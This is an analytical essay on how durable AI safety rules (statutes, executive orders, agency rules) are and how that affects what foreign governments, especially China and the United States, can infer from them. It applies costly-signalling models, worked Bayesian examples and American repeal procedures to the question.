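# Legal durability of AI safety rules and its effect on their credibility abroad

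## What a safety rule can tell a foreign government

Some governments regulate the companies that build advanced AI partly because they fear a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that its developers can no longer control. Other governments want to know how real that fear is. A state that slows down its own developers falls behind if its rival does not slow down too, so its willingness to hold back depends partly on whether it thinks the rival is also worried. It cannot observe the rival's worry, but it can observe the rival's conduct, and the rules that a government imposes on its own AI companies are among the most visible parts of that conduct.

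The problem is most acute between the United States and China. Hopes for a global approach to AI safety depend on the two cooperating, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and each sees the other as the problem. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). President Trump meanwhile kept rejecting AI guardrails in public, in contrast to the quiet talks described in Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise,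 according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). Officials in both capitals had to weigh contradictory evidence, which consisted mostly of statements.

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese premier Li Qiang's speeches about safety will not impress American leaders as long as every frontier AI company in China has worse safety and transparency practices than even the American company xAI. Binding domestic regulation would be more persuasive than speeches, the essay argues, if it were at least as strong as SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

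Analysts draw conclusions even from measures smaller than a safety rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw promise in a new Chinese body for international discussion of frontier AI risks because it raised the standing of experts who appear genuinely concerned about catastrophe. Carnegie judged that safety still ranked below economic growth in Chinese policy. Such a body is also easy to set up and does not restrain developers.

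### Signals and cheap talk

A signal is an action from which observers can infer something about the actor that they cannot see directly. In signalling theory, this hidden characteristic is the actor's "type", which here is whether a government is sincerely concerned about catastrophic AI risk.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report on signalling in AI policy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), stresses that an actor can send a signal without intending to. A legislature that passes a safety law to satisfy its own voters still gives foreign governments evidence to judge by, and perhaps better evidence than a gesture staged for their benefit.

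Staged gestures are suspect because insincere governments have reasons to make them too. For Little, in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, the central puzzle of persuasion is why anyone would listen to someone they know is trying to change their mind. One answer is that some messages are easier to send for those who have the truth on their side. Governments face the same difficulty at home. Posner and Vermeule (2006) argue in *The Credible Executive* that voters who see no credible signal of good motives cannot tell a well-motivated executive from a bad one, and so withhold powers they would have preferred to grant.

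A safety rule is evidence of a government's concern only if a concerned government would be more likely to adopt it than an unconcerned one. Suppose a Chinese ministry thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington is sincerely concerned about AI safety, and that a concerned government would adopt a certain rule 80 percent of the time and an unconcerned one 20 percent of the time. If Washington adopts the rule, the ministry should raise its estimate to 80 percent. If an unconcerned government would also adopt the rule 80 percent of the time, the estimate should stay at 50 percent, however impressive the rule looks.

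A costly signal is one that a government without the claimed motive would find too burdensome, or less worthwhile, to send. Rules on a country's own AI developers have some promise as costly signals, partly because they slow development, which hurts a government most if it cares only about winning. A government that privately thinks the danger is imaginary suffers the same delay and, in its own view, gets no safety in return, though it may still gain something else, such as a rival that relaxes.

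Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. Private diplomatic assurances are the standard example. Much of international AI diplomacy comes close to it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* reports that the binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI safety summit in 2023, was to meet again, and that the risk reports the G7 countries agreed on are voluntary.

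Cheap talk can still carry some information. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge can believe each other's hand signals because neither gains from a collision, and Little gives this kind of common interest as another answer to the puzzle. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, allow that officials who keep stressing the same goals over time may shift a rival's estimate somewhat. But a government that hopes its rival will slow down wants to be believed whether or not it means what it says, so its words alone are weak evidence.

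### Four kinds of cost

The usual classification of costly signals comes from the study of military crises. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) described tying hands and sinking costs as two ways for a leader to make a threat or promise believable. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that these differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. These two properties allow four combinations. Quek named the two that Fearon had not described and tested all four in survey experiments.

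| | Cost is the same whatever the government does later | Cost depends on what the government does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost falls at the start** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Cost falls later** | Installment cost | Tying hands |

CSET applied the scheme to AI. It first defines a costly signal as one for which the sender incurs a loss if it backs down. That definition is too narrow for this purpose, because a sunk cost is gone whether or not the sender backs down. The classification that follows is broader.

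**Tying hands** means making a commitment that will harm a government if it later breaks it, but not if it keeps it. In Fearon's version, the harm comes from a domestic audience that punishes a leader for failing to follow through. CSET's AI examples include a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. If a government later dropped the testing, its opponents could attack it for breaking a promise. But Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, doubt that American voters would penalise a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the breach seemed to benefit the country. Voters may be more likely to punish a leader for dropping a domestic safety rule, since the rule protects them, but only if they notice that it is gone.

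**A sunk cost** is one that the government incurs at once, whatever it does later. The standard military example is mobilising troops. CSET counts licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms as sunk costs, along with large investments in testing facilities. Companies bear much of the expense of a licence. The government's own sunk costs are the money for a licensing office, the political capital it spends on overcoming industry's objections, and any lead that its developers lose in the meantime. Sunk costs are a weak signal because a deceptive government can incur them too. In the case that Patell and Guest analyse, an aggressive state has even more to gain from looking restrained than a restrained state does, so it will match any sunk cost and wait for its opportunity.

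**An installment cost** falls due over time after the signal is sent. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it is an installment cost, which can soon become the larger of the two. Quek puts the total cost of the specialised infrastructure for holding nuclear weapons at existing airbases at $384 million, and the upkeep of a single base at about $260 million a year. For AI, CSET's examples are tools that account for the chips in data centers and sustained verification of AI systems.

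Most real signals combine more than one kind of cost, and AI rules do too. A licensing regime sinks some costs when it is set up and imposes others every year it runs. The timing of these costs also matters. Quek notes that when the United States has only announced a base, it has not yet sunk the cost of building it. Similarly, a safety law whose obligations begin in two years has nearly all of its cost ahead of it.

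Future costs raise a problem that sunk costs do not, because the sender may stop paying. Quek distinguishes installments that the sender cannot escape, as when dismantling something would cost more than maintaining it, from installments that it might default on. If the risk of default is serious, the signal needs support from another mechanism, such as tied hands. The legal form of a safety rule first matters here, because ten years of compliance costs will impress an observer only to the extent that it expects the rule to last ten years.

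**A reducible cost** is one that the government pays at the start and can recover by later acting as it promised. Quek remarks that someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable with bags already packed. Packing is a nuisance, but it makes leaving easier, and the effort is wasted if the person stays. Quek's examples for states include civil defence shelters, which cost money now and reduce losses if war comes. CSET's main AI example is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine. A government that has paid for this research will find it cheaper to demand safety evidence from developers later, and will have wasted some of the money if it gives up on safety. By the same reasoning, the testing facilities that CSET lists as sunk costs look partly reducible.

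### Concern today and conduct in five years

Safety rules come in four main forms. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. An executive order is a directive from the head of the executive branch, such as the American president, to government agencies. An administrative measure is a rule or guideline that a ministry or agency issues under powers it already holds. A voluntary commitment is a company's or state's public promise that is not itself legally enforceable.

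Some forms are easier to undo than others, and the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast thought this could matter as much as the wording. In their study of seventeenth-century England, which PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* summarises, they argued that the same rule has quite different effects when the sovereign can readily revise it than when the sovereign cannot.

When a rule is easy to revise, how much a foreign government can learn from it depends on whether it wants to know how concerned the other government is today or how the other country will behave in five years. A rule can be good evidence of one and poor evidence of the other. Suppose a president signs a strict order on AI developers over the strong objections of industry and half the cabinet. The order is good evidence of present concern, but if the next president can cancel it on taking office, it is poor evidence of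 the country's later conduct. A legislature might instead pass a durable safety law as part of a bargain over something else, with few members giving any thought to catastrophe. That law is little evidence of what anyone fears, but it may well constrain developers in five years.

Political scientists have an older version of this distinction. In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which earlier writers on international relations had often confused. Sinking costs is a form of signalling, and tying hands is a form of commitment. Patell and Guest draw a similar distinction for AI. They write that diplomacy may inform a rival about present American intentions but leave it uncertain how the United States would act once AI had made it far more powerful. Intentions can also change after the signal, through an election, new personnel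 or a change of mind. They call this type shift.

How an observer should react to the repeal of a safety rule also depends on who repealed it. In *Institutional commitments and democracy*, Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) draws on the political scientist Terry Moe's observation that a governing party might break its own agreement later and cannot stop a future government from breaking it. If a government scraps its own safety rule within a year, an observer has reason to doubt that it was ever worried. If a newly elected opponent scraps the rule, the observer should revise their forecast of the country's policy but has no new reason to doubt the first government's sincerity.

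Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes laws that restrict private parties, such as one that closes shops on Sundays, from those that restrict the government that adopts them, such as a constitutional ban on subsidies to state firms. Most AI safety rules resemble the Sunday law because their obligations fall on companies. They restrict the government only to the extent that it has made them hard for itself to change.

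The standard explanation of why a government would keep a rule it has come to dislike comes from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, who distinguished two kinds of credible commitment in 1991. North's *Institutions and Credible Commitment* sets out the distinction. A commitment has motivational credibility if the parties still want to honour it, as when a president who fears AI catastrophe keeps a revocable order in force. It has imperative credibility if they cannot do otherwise, either because someone compels them or because they have given up their freedom to choose, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before the Sirens sang. An example is a president who would like to drop a safety statute but lacks the votes in the legislature.

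Sánchez-Cuenca objects that the motivational kind is no commitment at all, because nobody needs to be bound to a plan that everyone already wants to follow. This seems right as a point about the word "commitment," but revocable rules still have some value as evidence. A government that keeps a burdensome rule it could drop at any time shows much more about what it wants than a government that has no choice. However, keeping the rule doesn't show what the next government will want.

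Imperative commitments also have limits. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that no institutional commitment is ever fully credible, since people can always override a rule if enough of them decide to. On his reading, even the article of the German constitution that declares certain other articles unchangeable can be amended. He also observes that the conditions that make a commitment hard to abandon make it hard to adopt. The safety rules that would most convince foreign governments are therefore the least likely to be adopted.

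### Durability, strictness and enforcement

Durability is the chance that a rule stays in force, with its obligations intact, over a given period. It is separate from strictness, which is how much the rule requires and of whom. An executive order can be strict but short-lived, and a statute can last for decades while requiring very little.

A strict rule does not necessarily show that a government is concerned about catastrophe, because governments have other reasons to be strict. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the European Union's regime covers more models and more risks than the American bills it examines. The additional risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. But the American bills all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and most also name loss of control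 over AI. They define catastrophe by high thresholds, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A foreign government trying to judge concern about catastrophe should therefore look at which risks a rule names as well as how heavy a burden it imposes.

Enforcement, meaning whether anyone makes the regulated companies or the government itself comply, is a separate matter. North wrote that his early work had given too little attention to enforcement and that he had come to see it as central to credible commitment. He thought enforcement was especially weak in politics because no mechanism directly enforces the bargains that politicians strike with voters.

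The American balanced-budget act of 1985, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, shows how a statute can fail to bind the legislature that passed it. The act set a goal of eliminating the federal deficit by 1991 and provided for automatic spending cuts if the government missed its targets. Sánchez-Cuenca notes that it exempted some crucial programmes and called for cuts only when the deviation was very large. Congress rewrote the schedule in 1987, and accounting tricks also helped the government evade the targets. The 1991 deficit was $265 billion. The exemptions made the act less strict, the new schedule showed that it was not durable, and the accounting tricks showed that it was poorly enforced. A foreign observer who knew only that Congress had put its promise into a statute would have missed all three problems.

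## What signalling models say about rules that can be undone

A foreign government might discount an easily reversed rule because insincere governments adopt such rules more readily, or because a later government may drop it. Nobody has measured the size of either effect for AI safety rules, but an example with invented numbers shows how both work.

### An order and a statute compared

Suppose, as before, that a Chinese ministry thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington is sincerely concerned about catastrophic AI risk. The ministry believes that a concerned American government would issue an executive order on AI safety 80 percent of the time, and an unconcerned one 30 percent of the time, perhaps to please voters. Statutes are harder to enact, so the ministry believes a concerned government would pass a statute 40 percent of the time and an unconcerned one 5 percent of the time.

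Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be applied by counting cases. Suppose 100 of 200 governments are concerned, and 80 concerned governments and 30 unconcerned ones issue an order. If Washington issues an order, the ministry should put the chance that Washington is concerned at 80 in 110, or 73 percent. Suppose also that 40 concerned governments and 5 unconcerned ones pass a statute. A statute then raises the estimate to 40 in 45, or 89 percent.

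The ministry also updates its estimate that the government is concerned if Washington does nothing. Of the 90 governments that issue no order, 20 are concerned, so the estimate falls to 22 percent. Of the 155 that pass no statute, 60 are concerned, so it falls only to 39 percent. The failure of Congress to pass a safety law is weaker evidence of low concern than the lack of an executive order, because most concerned governments would issue an order but fail to pass a statute.

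The calculation so far ignores how long the rule will last. The statute is better evidence because a concerned government is eight times as likely as an unconcerned one to pass it, while the ratio for the order is less than three. But durability can affect those ratios. A government that cares only about winning risks less by adopting a rule it can cancel next year, so it is more willing to adopt one for show.

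The ministry may also want to know whether the rule will still be in force in a few years. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a new government takes office in that time, and that a new government is equally likely to be concerned or unconcerned. The chance of an unconcerned new government is then 20 percent. Such a government always repeals an order but has the votes to repeal a statute only one time in five, so the order has an 80 percent chance of surviving and the statute has a 96 percent chance.

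| | Executive order | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| **Concerned governments that adopt it** | 80% | 40% |
| **Unconcerned governments that adopt it** | 30% | 5% |
| **Estimate of concern after adoption** | 73% | 89% |
| **Estimate of concern without adoption** | 22% | 39% |
| **Chance that the rule survives** | 80% | 96% |

The survival figures rest on the assumption that the government that adopted the rule never drops it. This overstates the order's durability, since 27 percent of orders in the example come from unconcerned governments. If those governments also repeal whenever they can, the order's chance of survival falls to 64 percent, while the statute's falls only to 95 percent.

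Turnover also makes what the ministry learned about motives less useful for predicting what later officeholders will want. The chance that whoever is in office a few years later will be concerned is 64 percent after an order and 73 percent after a statute. The statute's lead has shrunk from 16 percentage points to about 10. So for an observer looking years ahead, the statute's main advantage is that an unconcerned successor would struggle to repeal it.

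Economists have treated this kind of durability as a matter of degree. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best plan it can, is tempted to abandon it, and does so with a constant probability that the public knows. Full commitment and complete discretion are the two ends of the scale. A safety rule with a 10 percent chance of repeal each year would have a 59 percent chance of lasting five years. At 2 percent a year, the chance would be 90 percent.

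### The type-shift model

Patell and Guest use a formal model to study how a state should respond when a rival's intentions might change. State A is about to build AI powerful enough to let it impose its will on State B, which they call a decisive strategic advantage. State A is either restrained, meaning it would gain nothing by dominating B, or aggressive. A first sends a signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war while it still can. If B holds off, A acquires its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

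B would lose c in a war and V_B, which is larger, if A exploited it. If A refrained, B would lose nothing. So B has to weigh the certain loss from war against the risk of a greater loss later.

In the version with tied hands, A's signal creates a penalty, m, which A incurs only if it exploits its advantage. Exploitation is worth V_D to an aggressive A before the penalty. If m is at least V_D, even an aggressive A will refrain. Both types then send the same signal, which game theorists call a pooling equilibrium. B learns nothing about A's motives but doesn't need to, because the penalty restrains both types.

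Patell and Guest then suppose that a restrained A may turn aggressive before it acquires its advantage, with probability p. B's expected loss from holding off is p times V_B, so B holds off only if p is at most c/V_B. For example, if B's loss from war (c) would be a fifth of its loss from exploitation (V_B), B will tolerate at most a 20 percent chance that A turns aggressive.

This condition treats B as certain that A is restrained to begin with. Certainty would make sense if only restrained states sent the signal. But Patell and Guest apply the condition to the pooling case, in which aggressive states send it too, so B should be no more confident after the signal than before. If π is B's initial confidence that A is restrained, the chance that A starts out restrained and stays that way is π(1 − p). B should therefore hold off only if

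1 − π(1 − p) ≤ c/V_B.

The correction can change whether B attacks. Suppose c/V_B is 0.2, π is 0.9 and p is 0.15. Under the original condition, B holds off because 0.15 is less than 0.2. Under the corrected condition, the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.235, so B attacks. With initial confidence of 90 percent, B could tolerate at most about an 11 percent chance of a shift. If its initial confidence were below 80 percent, B would attack even if A's type could never change.

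### Why repeal matters

The condition has a further difficulty. In the pooling case, the penalty is large enough to deter an aggressive state, so the same penalty would deter a state that turned aggressive later. That shift should worry B only if the new leaders want domination more than the old aggressive type did, or if the penalty has disappeared.

Patell and Guest seem to have stronger temptation in mind, since they write that the costs of a signal may no longer suffice to bind decision-makers once the advantage arrives. Repeal produces the same result more simply, because a changed government that can repeal the rule can remove the penalty first and then do what the rule prohibited.

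To add repeal to the model, let r be the chance that an aggressive government removes the penalty, and assume that the penalty works for as long as it exists. B then holds off if r × [1 − π(1 − p)] is at most c/V_B. With the numbers above, an order that any leader can cancel (r = 1) leaves B facing a risk of 23.5 percent, which is too high for B to hold off. A statute that an aggressive leader could repeal only one time in five reduces the risk to 4.7 percent, even though B's opinion of the leaders is the same.

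This could support a strong argument that only rules that bind successors count. At best, a revocable order convinces the rival that today's government is sincere, which raises π to 1, but the rival still faces p, the chance of a change. If p alone is more than the rival can tolerate, no evidence about today's government will reassure it. American presidential elections come every four years, so p is not small.

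The argument is sound when the rival can tolerate very little risk. When it can tolerate more, evidence about the present government may be enough to make it hold off. If c/V_B is 0.3 and p is 0.15, for instance, B holds off as long as π is at least 82 percent, and a revocable order might raise π to that level. Patell and Guest also point out that a rival may need restraint to last only until the strategic situation changes, for example because the rival has caught up.

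How much risk a rival can tolerate depends on the stakes, which are extreme in Patell and Guest's model. B fears for its survival and has one chance to act. A government looking at another country's safety rules usually has less at stake. It is deciding whether to restrain its own developers as well, and it can reverse that decision. If Washington repealed a testing law, Beijing could loosen its own rules in response, and would lose only the ground its developers had given up in the meantime. A rival in that position can rely on a rule that might well be repealed. This would change if AI progress became so fast that a lead of a few months was decisive, because the rival might then notice the repeal too late.

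The temptation is also smaller. An unconcerned government that repeals a safety rule gets faster development, which is worth much less than world domination, so ordinary political consequences are more likely to deter it. But the problem has the same structure for safety rules, because the rival still has to consider who is in office now, who might replace them, and whether the replacements could remove the rule.

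Sunk costs are also more useful here than in Patell and Guest's model, where any cost high enough to deter an aggressive state from sending the signal would deter a restrained one too. Here, a concerned government may gain at least as much as an unconcerned one when a rival slows down, and it minds the delay to its own developers less.

### Costs already paid

A model from trade economics shows how a measure can reveal a government's motives even though everyone knows the measure will end. In *Promises, Promises*, the economist Dani Rodrik (1988) imagined a country that can get foreign aid only if it abolishes its import tariffs. A sincere reformer wants free trade and would stick to it. A "redistributive" government, which uses tariff revenue to reward its supporters, may abolish tariffs to get the aid and bring them back once the money has arrived. Rodrik's real example of backtracking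 was Zambia, where President Kenneth Kaunda broke with the International Monetary Fund in 1987 and returned to the old policies.

The public cannot tell which kind of government it has. If people expect tariffs to return, they buy imported goods now instead of saving, and investment falls. In Rodrik's two-period model, a reversal that people wrongly expect harms the economy as much as a real one.

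The reformer can remove the doubt by going further than it would otherwise want to and subsidising imports. The subsidy is wasteful for either government, but worse for the redistributive one, because it reduces the revenue meant for supporters and adds to the distortion from the tariffs that this government plans to restore. Above a certain level, the redistributive government would rather do without the aid than match the subsidy. The reformer is willing to set the subsidy at that level as long as it distorts the economy less than the public's doubts would.

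The subsidy stops in the second period because the reformer has no reason to continue it, and the public knows this from the start. The public would not believe a promise to continue it, but the signal works without one. By the same logic, an executive order that delayed the release of American AI models for six months would be good evidence of concern even if everyone expected the next president to cancel it, because the evidence comes from the delay, which no successor can undo.

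A new order is therefore weaker evidence than one that has been in force for a year, because most of its costs lie ahead. Governments can incur some of these costs earlier. *Signaling Commitment by Excessive Spending* (Glazer and Proost, 2008) shows that a leader who values a project highly can demonstrate this by committing to a minimum level of spending on it, even if cancelling the project would then waste money. A safety order accompanied by several years of non-refundable contracts for testing facilities would be such a signal.

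Some historical evidence supports Rodrik's argument. He cites Papageorgiou, Michaely and Choksi, who reviewed 37 trade liberalisations in 19 countries and found that reforms were much more likely to survive if they began with major measures than if they began gradually. They conjectured that credibility was part of the reason. But governments that start boldly may also have more political support, so the pattern doesn't show that boldness made the reforms last.

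Foreign rewards for a policy make it a weaker signal of the government's motives. In Rodrik's model, the redistributive government imitates the reformer only because of the aid, and more aid makes it more likely to do so. The same would be true if Beijing offered to slow its own developers in return for an American safety rule. The offer might well produce the rule, but the rule would then be weaker evidence that Washington feared a catastrophe than one adopted before any offer was made.

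Rodrik's model leaves out changes of government. The same government is in power in both periods, so once the public knows that government's type, it can predict policy. In the ministry's example, even someone certain that today's government is concerned would give its order only an 80 percent chance of surviving.

### Rules that governments keep although they could drop them

Keeping a rule it could drop reveals different things about a government in different circumstances. The economist Allan Drazen modelled this for fixed exchange rates in *Interest Rate Defense against Speculative Attack as a Signal* (2003). A government that promises to hold its currency at a fixed value can break the promise at any time. When speculators bet against the currency, the government can defend it by raising interest rates, which hurts the economy.

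Interest rate increases seem too small to defend a currency by making speculation more expensive. Drazen notes that if investors expected a devaluation of just 0.5 percent overnight, the annual interest rate would have to exceed 500 percent to make betting on it unprofitable. He argues that smaller increases sometimes succeed because they show how determined the government is.

In his model, each government has a hidden type, which is the cost it attaches to abandoning the fixed rate. Conditions and the cost of a defence change from one period to the next. In each period, only governments whose type is above a cutoff defend the currency. After a successful defence, investors can rule out every type below that cutoff.

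Suppose types are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The government defends its currency in a crisis with a cutoff of 40, so investors now know that its type is between 40 and 100. If the next crisis has a cutoff of 30, they learn nothing, because every remaining type would defend. If a third has a cutoff of 70, they should put the chance of a devaluation at 50 percent. Without the earlier defence, they would have put it at 70 percent.

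Observers judging a government's commitment to a safety rule should give more weight to how hard the rule was to keep than to how long it has been in force. Five years without pressure to drop a rule may show very little, but a president who keeps an order after a rival country releases a stronger model, with American developers demanding relief, shows a good deal of commitment. Bartolini and Drazen, in *When Liberal Policies Reflect External Shocks, What Do We Learn?*, reach a similar conclusion about countries that let capital move freely across their borders. When world interest rates are low, money flows into emerging markets and governments there widely allow it to leave again, but when rates are high, only the sufficiently committed governments do. Similarly, keeping a safety rule while a country's developers are far ahead may reveal little about its government's commitment.

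Cowen, Glazer and Zajc (2000), in *Credibility may require discretion, not rules*, argue that rules limit what people can do and so limit what observers can learn about their preferences. Since no rule lasts forever, they conclude that allowing discretion in some periods may produce more credibility than rules alone. This is the best reply to the view that only rules that bind successors are credible. If a statute forces a government unconcerned about AI safety to behave like a concerned one, foreign governments may not discover its lack of concern until the statute is repealed.

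Suppose that, in the ministry's example, a new government leaves the existing safety rule in place. If the rule is an order, the ministry can be certain that the government is concerned, because unconcerned governments in the example always repeal orders. If the rule is a statute, the ministry learns much less, because four out of five unconcerned governments fail to repeal it. Out of 100 new governments, 50 concerned and 40 unconcerned ones leave the statute in place, so the ministry's estimate of the chance that the government is concerned rises only from 50 to 56 percent.

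In practice, the order's survival would not prove that a new government is concerned, because governments also keep rules through neglect. If half of the unconcerned new governments neglected to cancel the order, its survival would raise the ministry's estimate to 67 percent, which is still higher than under the statute. But the ministry gets this evidence only after the new government has made its choice. Before the election, it faces a 20 percent chance that the order will be cancelled.

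A costly defence of a currency does not always work either. Hong Kong raised overnight interest rates to several hundred percent in October 1997 and kept its fixed exchange rate. Sweden had done much the same in September 1992, but its success was short-lived. Drazen also cites a study by Kraay of more than 300 speculative attacks, which argued that high interest rates were neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent a devaluation. A government may show real determination and then find that holding out does more economic harm than it can bear.

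### When strictness makes repeal more likely

The Swedish case suggests a problem with strict rules. Even a sincere government may give up a policy if conditions become bad enough, and a tough policy can itself make conditions worse. *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers* (Masson and Drazen, 1994) models a government that keeps a fixed exchange rate in good times but devalues if unemployment rises above a critical level. Defending the currency today shows that the government is tough, but it also raises unemployment. If unemployment is slow to fall, the government enters the next period closer to that critical level. A tough policy may therefore reduce the credibility of a promise not to devalue.

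Masson and Drazen tested this on the gap between French and German interest rates. Investors who think the franc may lose value against the mark want a higher return for holding francs, so the gap reflects their doubts. The data supported the hypothesis. The test covered only one pair of countries in one monetary system, but it shows that investors can believe a government is determined and still expect its policy to fail.

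The same could happen with a safety rule. Suppose that unconcerned governments always drop such orders, and that a concerned government would keep a mild one 95 percent of the time. If the ministry sees a mild order and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Washington is concerned, the order has a 57 percent chance of lasting. A strict order raises the estimate of concern to 75 percent, but it hurts developers so much that even a concerned government would keep it only 70 percent of the time. Its chance of lasting is therefore about 53 percent, so the ministry has less reason to plan around the strict order even though it is stronger evidence of concern.

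Masson and Drazen's model seems to contradict Rodrik's, in which a reformer gains credibility by going too far. But Rodrik's subsidy is expensive for only one period and doesn't make the reformer more likely to restore tariffs later, whereas in Masson and Drazen's model the damage persists and adds to the pressure for a reversal. So it matters whether the burden of a safety rule accumulates. If each year of mandatory testing puts a country's developers further behind, the pressure for repeal will grow. If companies mainly have to build a testing team and write procedures, most of the burden comes early, and the rule becomes easier to live with. A strict rule of this second kind could be good evidence of concern and fairly durable, even with no legal protection against repeal.

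Strictness can also send the wrong message. Drazen (1997), in *Policy Signaling in the Open Economy*, notes that a tough defence of a currency sometimes leads to more speculation against it, which is hard to explain if toughness shows only resolve. He suggests that policies may also reveal a government's resources. In his later paper, he adds that speculators may take a sharp rise in interest rates as a sign of low reserves or panic. Patell and Guest worry about a similar misreading in AI. If the Pentagon tightened its policy on autonomous weapons, rivals might conclude that it knew of new AI capabilities and speed up their own work.

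### Committing to the signal in advance

In the models so far, the government chooses its signal when it already knows how concerned it is. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, ask what would happen if it committed beforehand, for instance by legislation, to a rule for which signal to send in which circumstances. They model a state that wants to deter an attack but doesn't yet know how much it will care about the disputed territory. The law would fix how the state communicates its resolve once it knows, but would leave it free to fight or back down.

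Governments already have systems with some of these features. The American military's DEFCON alert levels link the level of threat to costly actions that foreign governments can observe. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Russians would know immediately if American forces lowered their alert, and that staying on alert was using up large amounts of spare parts.

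A government can signal its resolve at lower cost if it commits in advance. Normally a signal has to cost enough to put off imitators. But if the law already assigns a different action to each level of resolve, an unresolved government cannot choose the resolved government's action. The actions then need only be distinguishable, so the government can use the smallest costly action available. Sometimes it is less costly for the law to assign that action to the unresolved case. If a government is 90 percent likely to turn out resolved, for example, it will rarely have to take the action, and observers will learn that it is resolved when it does nothing.

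Sawada and colleagues compare committing in advance to a signalling rule with tying hands. Tying hands is better if a state can ensure that backing down would hurt it badly. If it can't, some states that lack resolve will bluff, and committing to a signalling rule serves the state better and makes war less likely. AI policy may be closer to the second case, since Patell and Guest question whether American voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary.

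The model is about threats, and a safety rule is meant to reassure, so the results may not transfer directly. A statute could require the government to suspend certain training runs whenever an independent body judged the risk to be above a set level. Foreign governments would learn from each suspension and from each period without one. But someone has to report the government's true level of concern, and a government that had stopped worrying would have little reason to report this honestly. The scheme also depends on the law that sets it up staying in force. If a new government can repeal that law, it can go back to choosing whichever signal suits it, and that signal is informative to observers only if the government would lose something by faking it.

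## How hard each kind of rule is to undo

The chances of repeal in the ministry's example were guesses. Real chances depend partly on whose agreement a government needs before it can drop a rule, how long this takes, and whether a court can stop it. In the United States, how easily a new president can reverse a policy depends on whether the previous administration made it by executive order, policy statement or agency rule, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*. A president cannot repeal a statute without Congress.

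### Repealing an American rule

A federal statute normally stays in force until Congress passes another that repeals or amends it. Both the House and the Senate must pass the new bill, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents block a bill by refusing to end debate. Congress can repeal a statute in days if nobody objects, but a contested repeal can take years and still fail. Republicans campaigned for years against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, and won the presidency and both chambers in 2016. In 2017 they tried to repeal much of the law under a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, but fell one vote short in the Senate.

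Neither the courts nor an earlier Congress can stop Congress from repealing a statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a law requiring federal agencies to get Congress's specific approval before using AI for sensitive work such as criminal investigations. That law could not fix the scope of later approvals, because it would itself be only a statute that Congress could override.

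A president can undo an executive order with one signature. This applies to any earlier order, whoever issued it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to inform workers of their rights over union dues. Clinton revoked the requirement in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Obama revoked it again in January 2009, each within about a month of taking office. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on his first day back in office in 2025.

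Congress can also nullify an order that rests on powers it gave the president. Courts can strike down an order that exceeds the president's authority, but they seldom have grounds to keep one in force.

Revoking an order is not always easy. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* discusses archival research by Andrew Rudalevige, who found that orders can emerge from long negotiations among agencies. A president who wants to replace an order, not just cancel it, may have to repeat those negotiations. An order also stays in force by default. Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, quotes a counselor to George W. Bush who described an order on budget earmarks as one "that future presidents have to repeal or live with." Revoking a popular order attracts attention that a president may prefer to avoid.

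An agency that wants to repeal one of its binding rules has to make a new rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires it to publish a proposal, invite public comments and give reasons for its decision, a process that often takes more than a year. Opponents can then challenge the repeal in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The ruling still allowed repeal, and an agency that gives better reasons can often repeal its rule.

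Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can quickly cancel a recent agency rule with simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. The Senate minority can't filibuster, as long as Congress acts within roughly 60 working days of receiving the rule. Rules from the last months of a presidency are especially exposed, because the next Congress gets a new period to cancel them. Once a rule is canceled, the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a law allowing it. A canceled rule can therefore be harder to restore than a revoked executive order, which any later president can reissue.

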